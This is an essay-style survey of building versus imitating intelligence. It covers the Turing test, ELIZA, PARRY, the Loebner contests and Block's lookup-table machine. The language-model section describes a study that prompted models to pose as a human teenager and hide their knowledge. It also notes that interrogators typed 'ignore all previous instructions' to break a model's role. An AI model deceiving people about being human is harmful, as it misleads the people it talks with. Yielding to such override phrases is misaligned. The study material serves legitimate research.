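# How hard it is to build intelligence, and how hard it is to imitate it

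## What it means to build intelligence or to imitate it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what people do with their minds, such as reason, learn, plan and use language. Researchers have pursued two different goals. One is a machine that has intelligence, which here means the capacity to solve new problems across many kinds of task, by whatever mechanism. The other is a machine that observers judge to be intelligent from its behaviour, whether or not it has that capacity. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since 1950 about how difficult each goal is and whether progress on one reveals much about the other.

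The ambiguity is as old as the field's name, which comes from a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, compares the proposal's wording with a later definition by Marvin Minsky, one of its four authors. The proposal described the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human being. In 1968, Minsky wrote of machines doing things that would *require* intelligence if people did them. A program can satisfy the 1955 wording by merely giving the right impression, but to satisfy Minsky's it must actually do the job. Even a pocket calculator meets Minsky's definition, because it does a job that takes intelligence in a person, yet few people would call it intelligent.

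### Turing's imitation game

Five years before the Dartmouth proposal, the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested a way round the problem of definition. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with the question "Can machines think?" but soon replaces it with a game. Turing argued that settling the question by the ordinary meaning of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll, and he later called the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". In the game, a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who exchanges typewritten messages with both and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, the machine's opponent is a man instead of a woman. People now use "Turing test"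 to mean this simpler version, in which a judge talks by text with a person and a machine and has to say which is the machine.

The set-up keeps looks and voices out of the contest and lets the judge raise almost any subject. Turing's sample questions run from sonnets to chess. The set-up also gives a result that people can check. In *Turing's Brainchild*, Dennett compares the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which makes it plain whether the ball went through when that would otherwise be a delicate judgement. On his account, people who doubt that the game measures thinking can still agree about who won.

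The game directly measures how much a player resembles a person. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the player waits about thirty seconds and answers 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721, and Turing may have made the error deliberately. He remarked in the same paper that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. A machine pretending to be a man must instead hide what it does well. Turing accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person and lose the game for that reason. He called this objection "a very strong one", and replied only that it need not worry anyone if a machine does manage to play well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Turing held that success gives good grounds for crediting a machine with intelligence like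 ours, but he never held that everything intelligent could succeed.

He also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. The interrogator would therefore be wrong in at least three games out of ten, compared with five out of ten for someone guessing at random.

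The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats those numbers as part of Turing's forecast, although people often take them for the test's pass mark. An experimenter can change both the length of the conversation and the judges' error rate. The more important conditions are that the judge knows one of the two players is a machine and that the machine does well over many trials, so a program that fools an unsuspecting user has not passed. John McCarthy, another of the Dartmouth proposers, wrote in a draft review of Haugeland's *Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1987) that the interrogator should also be sophisticated about AI and know what machines currently find difficult, since otherwise fooling the interrogator may be easy. A claim that a machine passes for intelligent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the judge and the length of the conversation, because a machine that fools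 a casual questioner for five minutes can still fail in an hour with an expert.

### Simulated and synthetic diamonds

In the book McCarthy was reviewing, *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), the philosopher John Haugeland compares simulated and synthetic diamonds. A simulated diamond looks like a diamond but is made of something else, while a synthetic diamond is a real diamond made in a laboratory or factory. The word "artificial" covers both. Haugeland thought "synthetic intelligence" would be a better name for what AI researchers were after, because they wanted real intelligence produced by an unusual route. Rapaport makes the same argument, and Law (1994), in *Searle, Subsymbolic Functionalism and Synthetic Intelligence*, makes it with rubies. According to Grinnell College's *Another Objection to the Turing Test*, the philosopher Jack Copeland distinguished a simulation that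 lacks essential features of the original from one that is exactly like the original except in how it came about, as artificially produced coal might be.

The distinction is easy to apply to diamonds because the trade defines a diamond as carbon with a particular crystal structure, regardless of how it looks. The Gemological Institute of America (GIA) counts both natural and laboratory-grown stones as diamonds, and excludes materials that only resemble them, such as cubic zirconia. GIA notes that even a trained gemologist cannot tell a laboratory-grown diamond from a natural one by sight, though a laboratory with the right instruments can.

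There is no agreed equivalent of the crystal structure for intelligence, and much of the dispute about "real" machine intelligence is over what it would be. Law looked for it in physical structure, and thought that networks modelled closely on the brain's neurons might deserve to be called "synthetic", unlike ordinary programs. Rapaport thinks it is the procedure, so a computer that carries out the steps of arithmetic really does arithmetic, and the same would go for any other kind of thinking that consists of steps a computer can follow. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, reject the comparison. They grant that a tsunami can be fake, like one in computer graphics, or artificial but real, like one set off by a bomb in the ocean. But they write that intelligence is arguably different, since "acting intelligently is being intelligent", and an agent without intelligence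 could not keep up the pretence on arbitrary topics.

The word "arbitrary" matters here. If intelligence is a capacity to solve new problems, a system could fake it by doing well on the questions people happen to ask while failing on others. Poole and Mackworth could accept that such a system is a fake, because it acts intelligently only on some problems. But under the same definition, a system that solves new problems of every kind is not a fake, whatever it is made of. Someone who objects to such a system because of its material is asking about consciousness or understanding, which is a different question from whether it can solve the problems.

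### Four senses of "hard"

The word "hard" needs as much care as the word "intelligence", because it can mean several things. A thing may be hard because no short program or set of rules will produce it. It may be hard to find, like the combination of a safe, which is only a few digits long but which a thief can find only by trying many combinations. It may need a lot of computation and data even when everyone knows the method, as a detailed weather forecast does. Or it may take many years of human work, which depends partly on the thing itself and partly on how many people are trying, what tools they have and whether they started in a sensible place.

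Turing touched on all four in the last part of his paper. On length, he said he would be surprised if good play in the imitation game needed more than 10⁹ binary digits. He compared this with estimates of 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ for the brain's storage capacity and 2 × 10⁹ for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Computing speed did not worry him, because parts of the machines of 1950 already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He estimated the labour from his own output of about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is about 1.1 × 10⁹), if "nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

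That calculation assumes that the sixty workers know what to write, so it leaves out the difficulty of finding the solution. Turing proposed to deal with this difficulty by writing a much simpler program that simulates a child's mind, and then educating it. He did not expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would try one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness does not have to wait for a random mutation to fix it. He did not estimate how long the search would take.

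A small example from the same paper shows how much the senses can differ. Turing had put a program on the Manchester computer, one of the first electronic machines, that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number not yet tried. The program was short and took little computation to run, but it was extremely hard to work out from its output alone. Recording every answer was not feasible either, since 10¹⁶ inputs at two seconds each would take more than 600 million years. Imitating the program from the outside was therefore much harder than building it had been, though anyone who had the instructions could reproduce its behaviour perfectly on another computer with enough memory. Turing used the case against people who infer, from our failure to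 find complete laws of human behaviour, that there are none.

### Imitation as a goal and as a training method

"Imitation" can mean a goal or a way of training. In Turing's game, the goal is for the machine to be taken for a person. In machine learning, a system trains by learning to reproduce examples, and nobody need be fooled. Either can occur without the other. ELIZA, a conversation program from 1966 that some users credited with understanding, followed rules its programmer had written by hand and learned nothing from examples. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which McCarthy describes, learned by imitation in order to play checkers well. It scored each position with a formula that weighed features such as the number of kings and control of the centre, and it replayed master games and adjusted the weights until the formula predicted the moves that experts thought good.

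Language models, the systems behind present-day chatbots, learn by imitation on a far larger scale. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable values, often many billions. In the first stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next token, which is a word or a piece of one). The training program then compares this forecast with the word that actually follows. The penalty is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the network gave that word, so it is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for a quarter, and about 10 bits for a thousandth. The program shifts all the adjustable values slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of words. The second stage is still imitation, but developers tune the model on a much smaller set of examples,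 typically requests paired with good answers, so that it answers questions instead of only continuing the text. The third stage is reinforcement learning, which means training by reward for results. The model writes its own answers, and each gets a score from people's preferences, from a second model that predicts those preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs correctly. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Because the model doesn't need an example to copy, it can in principle arrive at a method that no person has written down.

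Turing argued that reward alone would be a poor way to start, because the amount of information a pupil receives from rewards and punishments cannot exceed their number. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be very sore by the end. Learning from text, by contrast, provides a correction at every word.

The first stage of this training does not reward a model for deceiving a judge. But a system that predicts human writing well will produce writing that sounds human, so it may pass for a person as a by-product. We can't tell whether it can also solve new problems just from knowing that it learned by imitation. People who call language models "mere imitators" often judge what the models can do by how they were trained.

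### Three claims about the two goals

These distinctions help separate the claims in a familiar line of thought about AI. The first is that a convincing imitation of intelligence can be easy to produce. How plausible that is depends on the judge, the length of the questioning, and whether "easy" refers to the size of the program, the computation or the labour. The second is that real intelligence is hard. Someone might accept this in one sense of "hard" and reject it in another, because intelligence could have a fairly short description and still be very hard to find.

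The third claim is that success at imitation does not show that real intelligence is near. This is a claim about evidence, and it does not follow from the other two. Even if simple tricks work for five minutes and real intelligence is very hard to produce, it could still be true that no trick survives a month of expert questioning. A machine that survived the month would then be strong evidence of real intelligence. The third claim is also open to abuse, because people tend to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Anyone who always does this can keep making the claim whatever machines achieve.

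## Programs that pass for human in conversation

Between 1964 and 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA, usually called the first chatbot. It held almost no information about the world and could not draw conclusions from what users typed, yet some users took it for a person. Programs that aimed to pass for human kept using its methods for decades, and they are simple enough to trace through a whole reply.

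### How ELIZA builds a reply

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program of the same name that has two parts. One is a general procedure for taking sentences apart and reassembling them, and the other is a script that lists keywords and the rules that go with each. The procedure reads the script as data, so a new script gives the program a new character or even a new language, and by 1966 there were scripts in Welsh and German. DOCTOR, the script that made ELIZA famous, imitates a therapist in the style of the psychologist Carl Rogers, turning the patient's remarks back into questions.

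The program first scans the user's sentence from left to right for keywords. Each keyword has a rank, and the highest-ranked one decides which rules apply. In DOCTOR "computer" has rank 50, "alike" has 10, "my" has 2 and "I" has 0, so almost any sentence that mentions a computer gets a reply such as "Do computers worry you". Weizenbaum illustrates the use of ranks with the sentence "I know everybody laughed at me". People who talk about everybody usually have somebody in mind, so he ranked "everybody" above "I", and the program can answer "Who in particular are you thinking of" instead of just repeating the sentence.

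During the same scan the program swaps pronouns, so that "my" becomes "your", "me" becomes "you" and "you" becomes "I". It then tries the winning keyword's patterns until one fits. The pattern cuts the sentence into numbered pieces. Each pattern has several reply templates, which specify some stock words and the pieces to copy in after them. The program uses the templates in turn, so it does not repeat one until it has used them all.

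The appendix to Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* contains the DOCTOR script, so readers can trace a line of his sample conversation. The user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." "Well" is not a keyword, so when the scan reaches the comma, the program deletes everything before it. It changes "my" to "your" and "me" to "you", which leaves "your boyfriend made you come here". The highest-ranked keyword is "my". Its first pattern requires a family word such as "mother" or "father" somewhere after "your", and fails because "boyfriend" is not on the family list. The second pattern requires only the word "your", with anything before and after it, so it matches and splits the sentence into an empty piece, "your", and "boyfriend made you come here". The first template under that pattern is "your" followed by the third piece, so ELIZA prints YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE.

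Whenever "my" is the highest-ranked keyword in a sentence, ELIZA also builds a second reply from that sentence and stores it. Much later in the conversation, the user types only "Bullies", which contains no keyword, so ELIZA prints the stored reply, a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend. It reads as though a therapist had been thinking about the boyfriend all along and had now seen a connection. When ELIZA has neither a keyword nor a stored reply, it prints stock phrases such as "Please go on" and "What does that suggest to you".

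All this took very little code or memory. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *ELIZA Reanimated*, recovered an early version of the code from Weizenbaum's papers and got it running again in December 2024 on an emulator of the original computer. The code is about 2,600 lines long, including the functions that handle lists of words. The computer, an IBM 7094, gave users about 32,000 36-bit words of memory, or roughly 1.2 million bits. That is less than a five-hundredth of the storage Turing thought a machine would need to play his game well.

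### The therapist's role and the ELIZA effect

Weizenbaum chose the role of therapist because a psychiatric interview is one of the few kinds of conversation in which one party can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. In most other conversations, the same reply would expose the program's ignorance. A program playing a therapist therefore doesn't need to store facts, and users don't feel the need to test its knowledge, since patients do not normally quiz their doctors.

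Weizenbaum pointed out that speakers themselves contribute the background knowledge, insight and reasoning they credit to the other party. People now call this tendency the ELIZA effect. He reported that some of his subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Others knew it was a program and still confided in it. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* takes its title from this behaviour.

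People did not have to be stupid to be fooled by ELIZA. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that the illusion depends on the ordinary process by which people give meaning to what they hear, and that nobody could hold a conversation without it. Weizenbaum compared it to a cocktail party, where guests keep up conversations they only half follow. Shrager's larger claim is that Weizenbaum built ELIZA mainly to study how people interpret machines. Weizenbaum's 1966 paper proposes such experiments, including one on how to write a script that stays credible over a long period, but he never carried them out.

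Weizenbaum had already suggested a way to measure this. In a 1962 article about a program that played the board game gomoku, "How to make a computer appear intelligent", he wrote that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program is setting out to fool some observers for some time. As Shrager quotes him, success is the percentage of observers who are fooled, multiplied by the length of time before they catch on. A program that fools half its users for ten minutes scores the same as one that fools all of them for five. Weizenbaum meant this as mockery, but it is a sensible measure of passing for intelligent, and better than the one used by most later experimenters, who fixed the time in advance and reported only the percentage.

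Weizenbaum wrote that the crucial test of understanding is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they hear, not whether they can keep a conversation going. ELIZA fails this test because it discards nearly everything the user types. A user could say that he was unmarried and later complain about his wife, and the program would not detect the contradiction. Weizenbaum added that a better program would need to reveal its misunderstandings so that the user could correct them, whereas one of ELIZA's main objectives had been to conceal them.

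### PARRY and the psychiatrists

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford University who had advised Weizenbaum, gave his program the patient's role. PARRY, from 1971, simulates a man with paranoid beliefs. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) explains that the program searches each question for phrases that it classes as hostile, friendly or neutral. "You belong in a hospital" counts as hostile, and so does a question about the patient's sex life. The program keeps numbers for fear, anger and mistrust. A hostile phrase raises fear, anger or both, and mistrust rises with them. Friendly and neutral phrases lower all three. The program then picks a prewritten sentence from a list that depends on the topic and the three numbers. If it can't classify any phrase, it asks what the interviewer means, carries on with the topic, or starts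 a new one.

Unlike ELIZA's, PARRY's replies depend on a mood that builds up over the interview. But as with ELIZA, the role the program plays makes its failures to understand hard to notice. A paranoid patient may be evasive, keep returning to gangsters or ignore a question altogether, and a psychiatrist will take all of it as a symptom.

Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real paranoid patient by teletype, without knowing that either was a program. Colby and Hilf then mailed pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one of the two "patients" was a computer, and asked which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right and 20 were wrong. They sent the same material to 100 computer scientists, who they thought might be better at recognizing a program. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right and 35 were wrong, so both groups did about as well as they would have by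 guessing.

Several features of the design helped the program. Colby and Hilf did not tell the interviewers that a program was involved, because they wanted to avoid "irrelevant" questions, so the interviewers had no reason to try to expose one. The judges who did know could only read what somebody else had asked. According to the draft book chapter *Validation* (1974), an assistant between the interviewers and PARRY also retyped any question that contained a spelling mistake, because the program could not cope with the slightest error. Colby and Hilf conceded that PARRY would fail if judges who knew both psychiatry and computing could interview it themselves.

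Colby and Hilf (1973), in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, then tested a version of PARRY that printed its sentences at random, whatever the interviewer had typed. They sent transcripts of its interviews, again paired with those of patients, to 200 psychiatrists. Of the 69 who answered, 34 correctly identified the program and 35 did not, so the random version passed too. Since a program can pass this test without reading the questions, passing it is no evidence that the program understands them.

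The same judges could tell the difference when asked a more specific question. Psychiatrists rating bizarreness, for example, gave the patients an average of about 2.4, PARRY 3.5 and the random version 4.9. The transcripts contained the information needed to tell them apart, but people who had to choose between "human" and "machine" did not use it. Perhaps they did not know which oddities came from the illness and which from the computer. Weizenbaum responded with a parody in which he announced a model of an autistic child that responds exactly as such a patient does, "that is, not at all", and therefore runs on a typewriter with no computer attached.

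### The Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

The first public contest took place at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991, with a prize from Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment. Shieber (1994), who was one of the referees, describes it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. The committee knew that no program of the time had any chance in an open conversation, so it limited each program and each human participant to one announced topic and required the judges to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". The organisers found the ten judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special knowledge of computing.

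Equipment trouble cut the human participants from four to two and the conversations from about fifteen minutes to seven. Each judge ranked the six programs and two people from least to most human, and drew a line between those they believed were machines and those they believed were people. On average the judges placed both people above all six programs. But five of the ten judges put the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, on the human side of the line, and in all the judges mistook a program for a person eight times out of a possible sixty. Three judges also mistook a woman who was an expert on Shakespeare for a computer, and one of them thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

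Weintraub's announced topic was "whimsical conversation". Shieber points out that this is a style, not a topic. It protected the program because sensible answers looked human and nonsense could pass as whimsy. Shieber called the strategy "PARRY's finesse", after Colby's program. Much of the rest was ELIZA's method of repeating the judge's words with the pronouns changed. The program sometimes did this badly, as when it turned the judge's "aren't you?" into "aren't i?" When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would expose his own program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether it came back later, or repeating the same question several times, but the rules prohibited both.

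Apart from his objections to the rules, Shieber thought that any contest easy enough for the programs of 1991 would reward tricks, and that annual prizes would then encourage more of them. He compared it to an imaginary prize for human-powered flight set up in 1492. A man with springs on his shoes wins in the first year, the others build bigger springs, and after twenty-five years the organisers announce that there has been little progress in flight. Meanwhile, the knowledge needed for flight would be growing in anatomy and the study of materials, without affecting the contest's results. His argument has held up well, since the programs that eventually did well at passing for human came out of general work on predicting text and owed little or nothing to the contest entries.

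Later organisers dropped the limit on topics, and the contestants found other ways to limit the conversation. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, the 1997 winner, CONVERSE, had strong opinions ready about a news story from the night before, so it could steer the judge towards topics its makers had prepared. The 1998 winner claimed to be a fourteen-year-old girl stranded on a desert island and appealing for help over the internet, so judges were unlikely to penalise it for avoiding unrelated topics.

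The best-known program of this kind is Eugene Goostman, which played a thirteen-year-old boy from Odesa in Ukraine. In June 2014 the University of Reading held a contest of five-minute conversations at the Royal Society in London. It announced that the program had passed the Turing test by convincing 33% of the judges, or ten out of thirty, using the 30% in Turing's forecast as the pass mark. The boy's age excused gaps in his knowledge, and his nationality excused his poor English and any references he missed. These excuses covered almost every failure, but two thirds of the judges still recognized that he was a program.

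### A person inside the machine

Hiding a person inside a supposed machine takes less work than writing a program. The Turk, a mechanical figure that Wolfgang von Kempelen first showed in Vienna in 1770, beat chess players across Europe and America for decades because a strong player sat inside the cabinet and worked its arm. Businesses have used the same idea. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors who believed that its AI completed customers' purchases. According to the indictment, the software completed effectively none of the purchases by itself, and workers in the Philippines and elsewhere entered the orders by hand. Such arrangements are easy to design, but every extra customer needs more of somebody's time. They also differ from other imitations because a person really is able to do the task,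 and the deception is only about where that ability lies. Exposing the Turk therefore required opening the cabinet, since the player inside could answer hard moves.

### Language models against real people

By 2025 the programs in such tests were language models, and the tests were much better. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran what most scholars regard as the standard form of Turing's game. The interrogator chats for five minutes on a split screen with both players, known in the study as "witnesses". The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a version of the study in May 2026.

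The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds and acted as the interrogator in four of them. They could talk about any topic. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and a version of ELIZA with the DOCTOR script. A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human. ELIZA was included as a check, because if the interrogators could not tell even a program from the 1960s from a human, a win rate near 50% for the others would only mean that people were guessing.

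| Witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without it | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A prompt is text that a model receives before the conversation starts. All the language models got a short one with the rules of the Turing test they were in, some recent news, and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. The persona prompt added a character, a nineteen-year-old who likes video games, is a bit nerdy and introverted, and does not try very hard to convince anyone. The model was to leave out apostrophes and final full stops, use a little slang, keep most replies under five words, and not pretend to know much about the world. The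 software also delayed each reply by about the time a person would need to type it, roughly 0.3 seconds per character, and even a twenty-character reply took at least seven seconds.

ELIZA's score was well below 50% in both groups, so the interrogators were not just guessing. With the persona, LLaMa's score was not reliably different from 50% among the undergraduates but was above 50% on Prolific. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored clearly above 50% in both groups, which means that people picked it more often than they picked the actual person. A perfect copy of an average participant would score only 50%, because interrogators could not tell the two apart. At 73%, the interrogators could detect a difference, but they mistook GPT-4.5 for the human because it fitted their idea of a human better than the real participants did.

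The interrogators' questions help to explain this. In 61% of games they made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour and experiences. (A game could fall into several categories.) In 19% they asked whether the witness was human. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had in mind. The reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts were mostly about style and the flow of the conversation, such as a typing error or a witness who kept avoiding questions, though some had only a feeling.

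The most successful interrogators made strange remarks to see how the witness would respond, or typed commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", which can make a language model drop its role. Interrogators were also right more often when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. The models had to hide how much they knew about nearly everything, much as Turing's player had to hide how well it could add.

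### What the persona prompt changed

The prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36% to 73%, and raised LLaMa's by about half. It involved no training, so GPT-4.5's adjustable values were the same in both conditions, and so was whatever capacity it had to solve new problems. The extra 37 percentage points therefore came from a change in how the model used that capacity, and much of that change consisted of instructions to write briefly and appear less knowledgeable.

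Interrogators picked GPT-4o and ELIZA as human about equally often, although GPT-4o can write working programs and answer examination questions and ELIZA cannot add two numbers. Many of those who chose ELIZA did so because it did not behave like the chatbots they knew. "I don't think AI would be so rude", one wrote. The gap between two programs' scores is therefore not a reliable measure of the gap in their abilities, and it can be large even when their abilities are equal.

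A low score without the persona also does not show that the model was unable to do better. Developers train chat models to write like helpful assistants, in full sentences and with good punctuation, and people have learned to recognise that style. The models seem to have lacked either information about which style would work or a tendency to use it. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen draws a similar distinction between being able to appear human and being able to figure out what that would take. The researchers did the figuring out themselves, by trying five prompts and seven models in an earlier study and keeping the combinations that did best.

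Jones and Bergen dismiss the objection that the credit belongs to the people who wrote the prompt as "a distinction without a difference". They argue that ELIZA's successes also belong to its programmer, and that a developer could train a model to behave this way with no prompt at all. Their argument is right if the question is whether such a system can pass for a person, because anyone who wants to deceive strangers online can also write a prompt. It is less convincing if passing is supposed to be evidence of intelligence, because working out how to seem human to a particular audience is itself a problem, and here people had solved most of it.

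The persona may also be just a repeat of Eugene Goostman, a teenager from whom nobody expects much. In both cases, short, casual answers give an interrogator little to work with, and the character has an excuse for ignorance. Jones and Bergen reply that a machine in this kind of test has to seem more human than a real person who is answering at the same time, so simple tricks might explain a failure but can't by themselves explain success. This slightly overstates the case, because if interrogators decide mainly by style, the witness with the more convincing style can win without being better at anything else. But style alone would not have raised ELIZA's score to 73%. Nobody restricted the topics or banned trick questions, as the Loebner committee had, and a witness who gave irrelevant answers to small talk would have stood out beside a person who gave relevant ones. GPT-4.5 had to respond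 sensibly to whatever the interrogator said, and the persona then made the responses sound human.

### Untrained judges and short conversations

McCarthy had wanted judges who know what machines find difficult, but the interrogators were ordinary people. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequency of chatbot use predicted accuracy consistently across the two groups. They concluded that accuracy varied little with background, but wrote that only a test with experts in AI or psychology could show whether anyone can reliably tell the programs from people. Paying interrogators for correct answers might also affect accuracy.

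Trained judges might well do better. Interrogators in the study rarely used the most effective lines of questioning, which would take a minute to teach. The undergraduates, who could ask about the campus and its slang, were somewhat harder to fool than the Prolific workers. Interrogators also chose GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they chose the real person, so those who learned the results of many games might correct for this error. But a developer who knew what the trained judges were going to try could prepare a model for it, and both models that passed are old by the standards of late 2026.

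Jones and Bergen chose five minutes because Turing had mentioned that figure, and agreed that longer conversations might be more demanding. They later ran a replication with fifteen minutes. Nearly 500 people took part across all the experiments, and according to UC San Diego, the models passed for human at both lengths. Tripling the time therefore did not help the interrogators enough, though it probably would have exposed Weintraub's program or ELIZA, whose repetitions pile up. In Weizenbaum's terms, the models fooled a larger share of people and fooled them for longer. Fifteen minutes is still a short time in which to find the limits of what a witness can do, and Shieber, a harsh critic of the first Loebner contest, argued in 2007 that the length of the questioning greatly affects what a pass can prove.

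## What imitation costs as questioning gets longer

A program would not need to reason if it had a lookup table containing a suitable reply to everything a judge might type. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy remarked in 1956 that a machine with a big enough table would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking, although few people would say that it thought. Critics of the Turing test have often used the example since. Its strength as an objection depends partly on how big the table has to be.

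### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block worked the idea out in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He starts with every sequence of sentences that people could type in an hour. English has a limited number of words and people type at a limited speed, so the number of sequences is enormous but finite. A large team of programmers picks out the sequences in which one party's contributions are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say at a teletype.

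During the test, the judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way until the hour is up. A smaller version stores a tree, with one reply to each thing the judge might say and, below each reply, a branch for each thing the judge might say next.

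The machine responds sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that conversation. Block compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so the brilliance in his play is theirs.

Block concluded that no pattern of behaviour, actual or potential, is enough for intelligence, because it also matters how a system produces the behaviour. He ruled out only processes as poor as searching a list. In his view, an intelligent machine need not work as people do, and Martians with a quite different psychology could be intelligent. He also thought that a machine's intelligence would be its own, rather than its makers', if they had given it ways of learning and solving problems.

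Some objections are easy to answer. The machine would know nothing of this week's news, but an intelligent castaway wouldn't either. It works only for tests up to a fixed length, but people have a limit too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's defect lies in its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings.

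The size of the table is a more serious problem, and Block accepted that it might make the machine physically impossible. His argument survives this because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. But people who treat a pass as *evidence* of intelligence need to know how likely it is that something unintelligent would pass, and a machine that cannot exist doesn't make that more likely.

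### How fast the table grows

The number of possible conversations multiplies with every turn, a pattern known as combinatorial explosion. A judge who chose among only ten remarks each time could produce a hundred sequences in two turns and ten billion in ten. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Starting from that estimate, Block arbitrarily assumed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation takes a hundred sentences. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

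The predictability of English gives another way to count what the judge could say. Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit of information per character, or about five per word. A stretch of talk that carries *n* bits is one of roughly 2ⁿ possibilities. At a natural speaking rate of 200 words a minute, the judge can choose among the following numbers of sequences.

| Length of the judge's questions | Words | Bits | Possible sequences |
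|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 33 | 167 | 10⁵⁰ |
| 30 seconds | 100 | 500 | 10¹⁵⁰ |
| 1 minute | 200 | 1,000 | 10³⁰¹ |
| 5 minutes | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10¹⁵⁰⁵ |
| 1 hour | 12,000 | 60,000 | 10¹⁸⁰⁶² |

The computer scientist Drew McDermott, in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), reached a similar figure for an hour in a different way. He limited the judge to 500 characters a turn, mostly common words, and found about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs for a single turn, which gives 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ for fifty turns. (He prints 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, but the error doesn't affect his argument.) Block's number is much smaller because he allowed only 2,000 words in the hour and discarded nearly all grammatical sentences as meaningless. These are all crude estimates, but even the smallest is far too large for anyone to build the table, and doubling the memory adds only one bit of conversation,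 or about a fifth of a word.

### How long a table could last

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, asks how long a conversation the largest possible table could support. He assumes that storing a bit takes a space at least as large as a cube 10⁻³⁵ metres across, roughly the scale at which physicists expect ordinary ideas of space to stop applying. A cubic metre can then hold at most 10¹⁰⁵ bits. The part of the universe that could have affected us since the big bang is smaller than 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, so it holds at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰.

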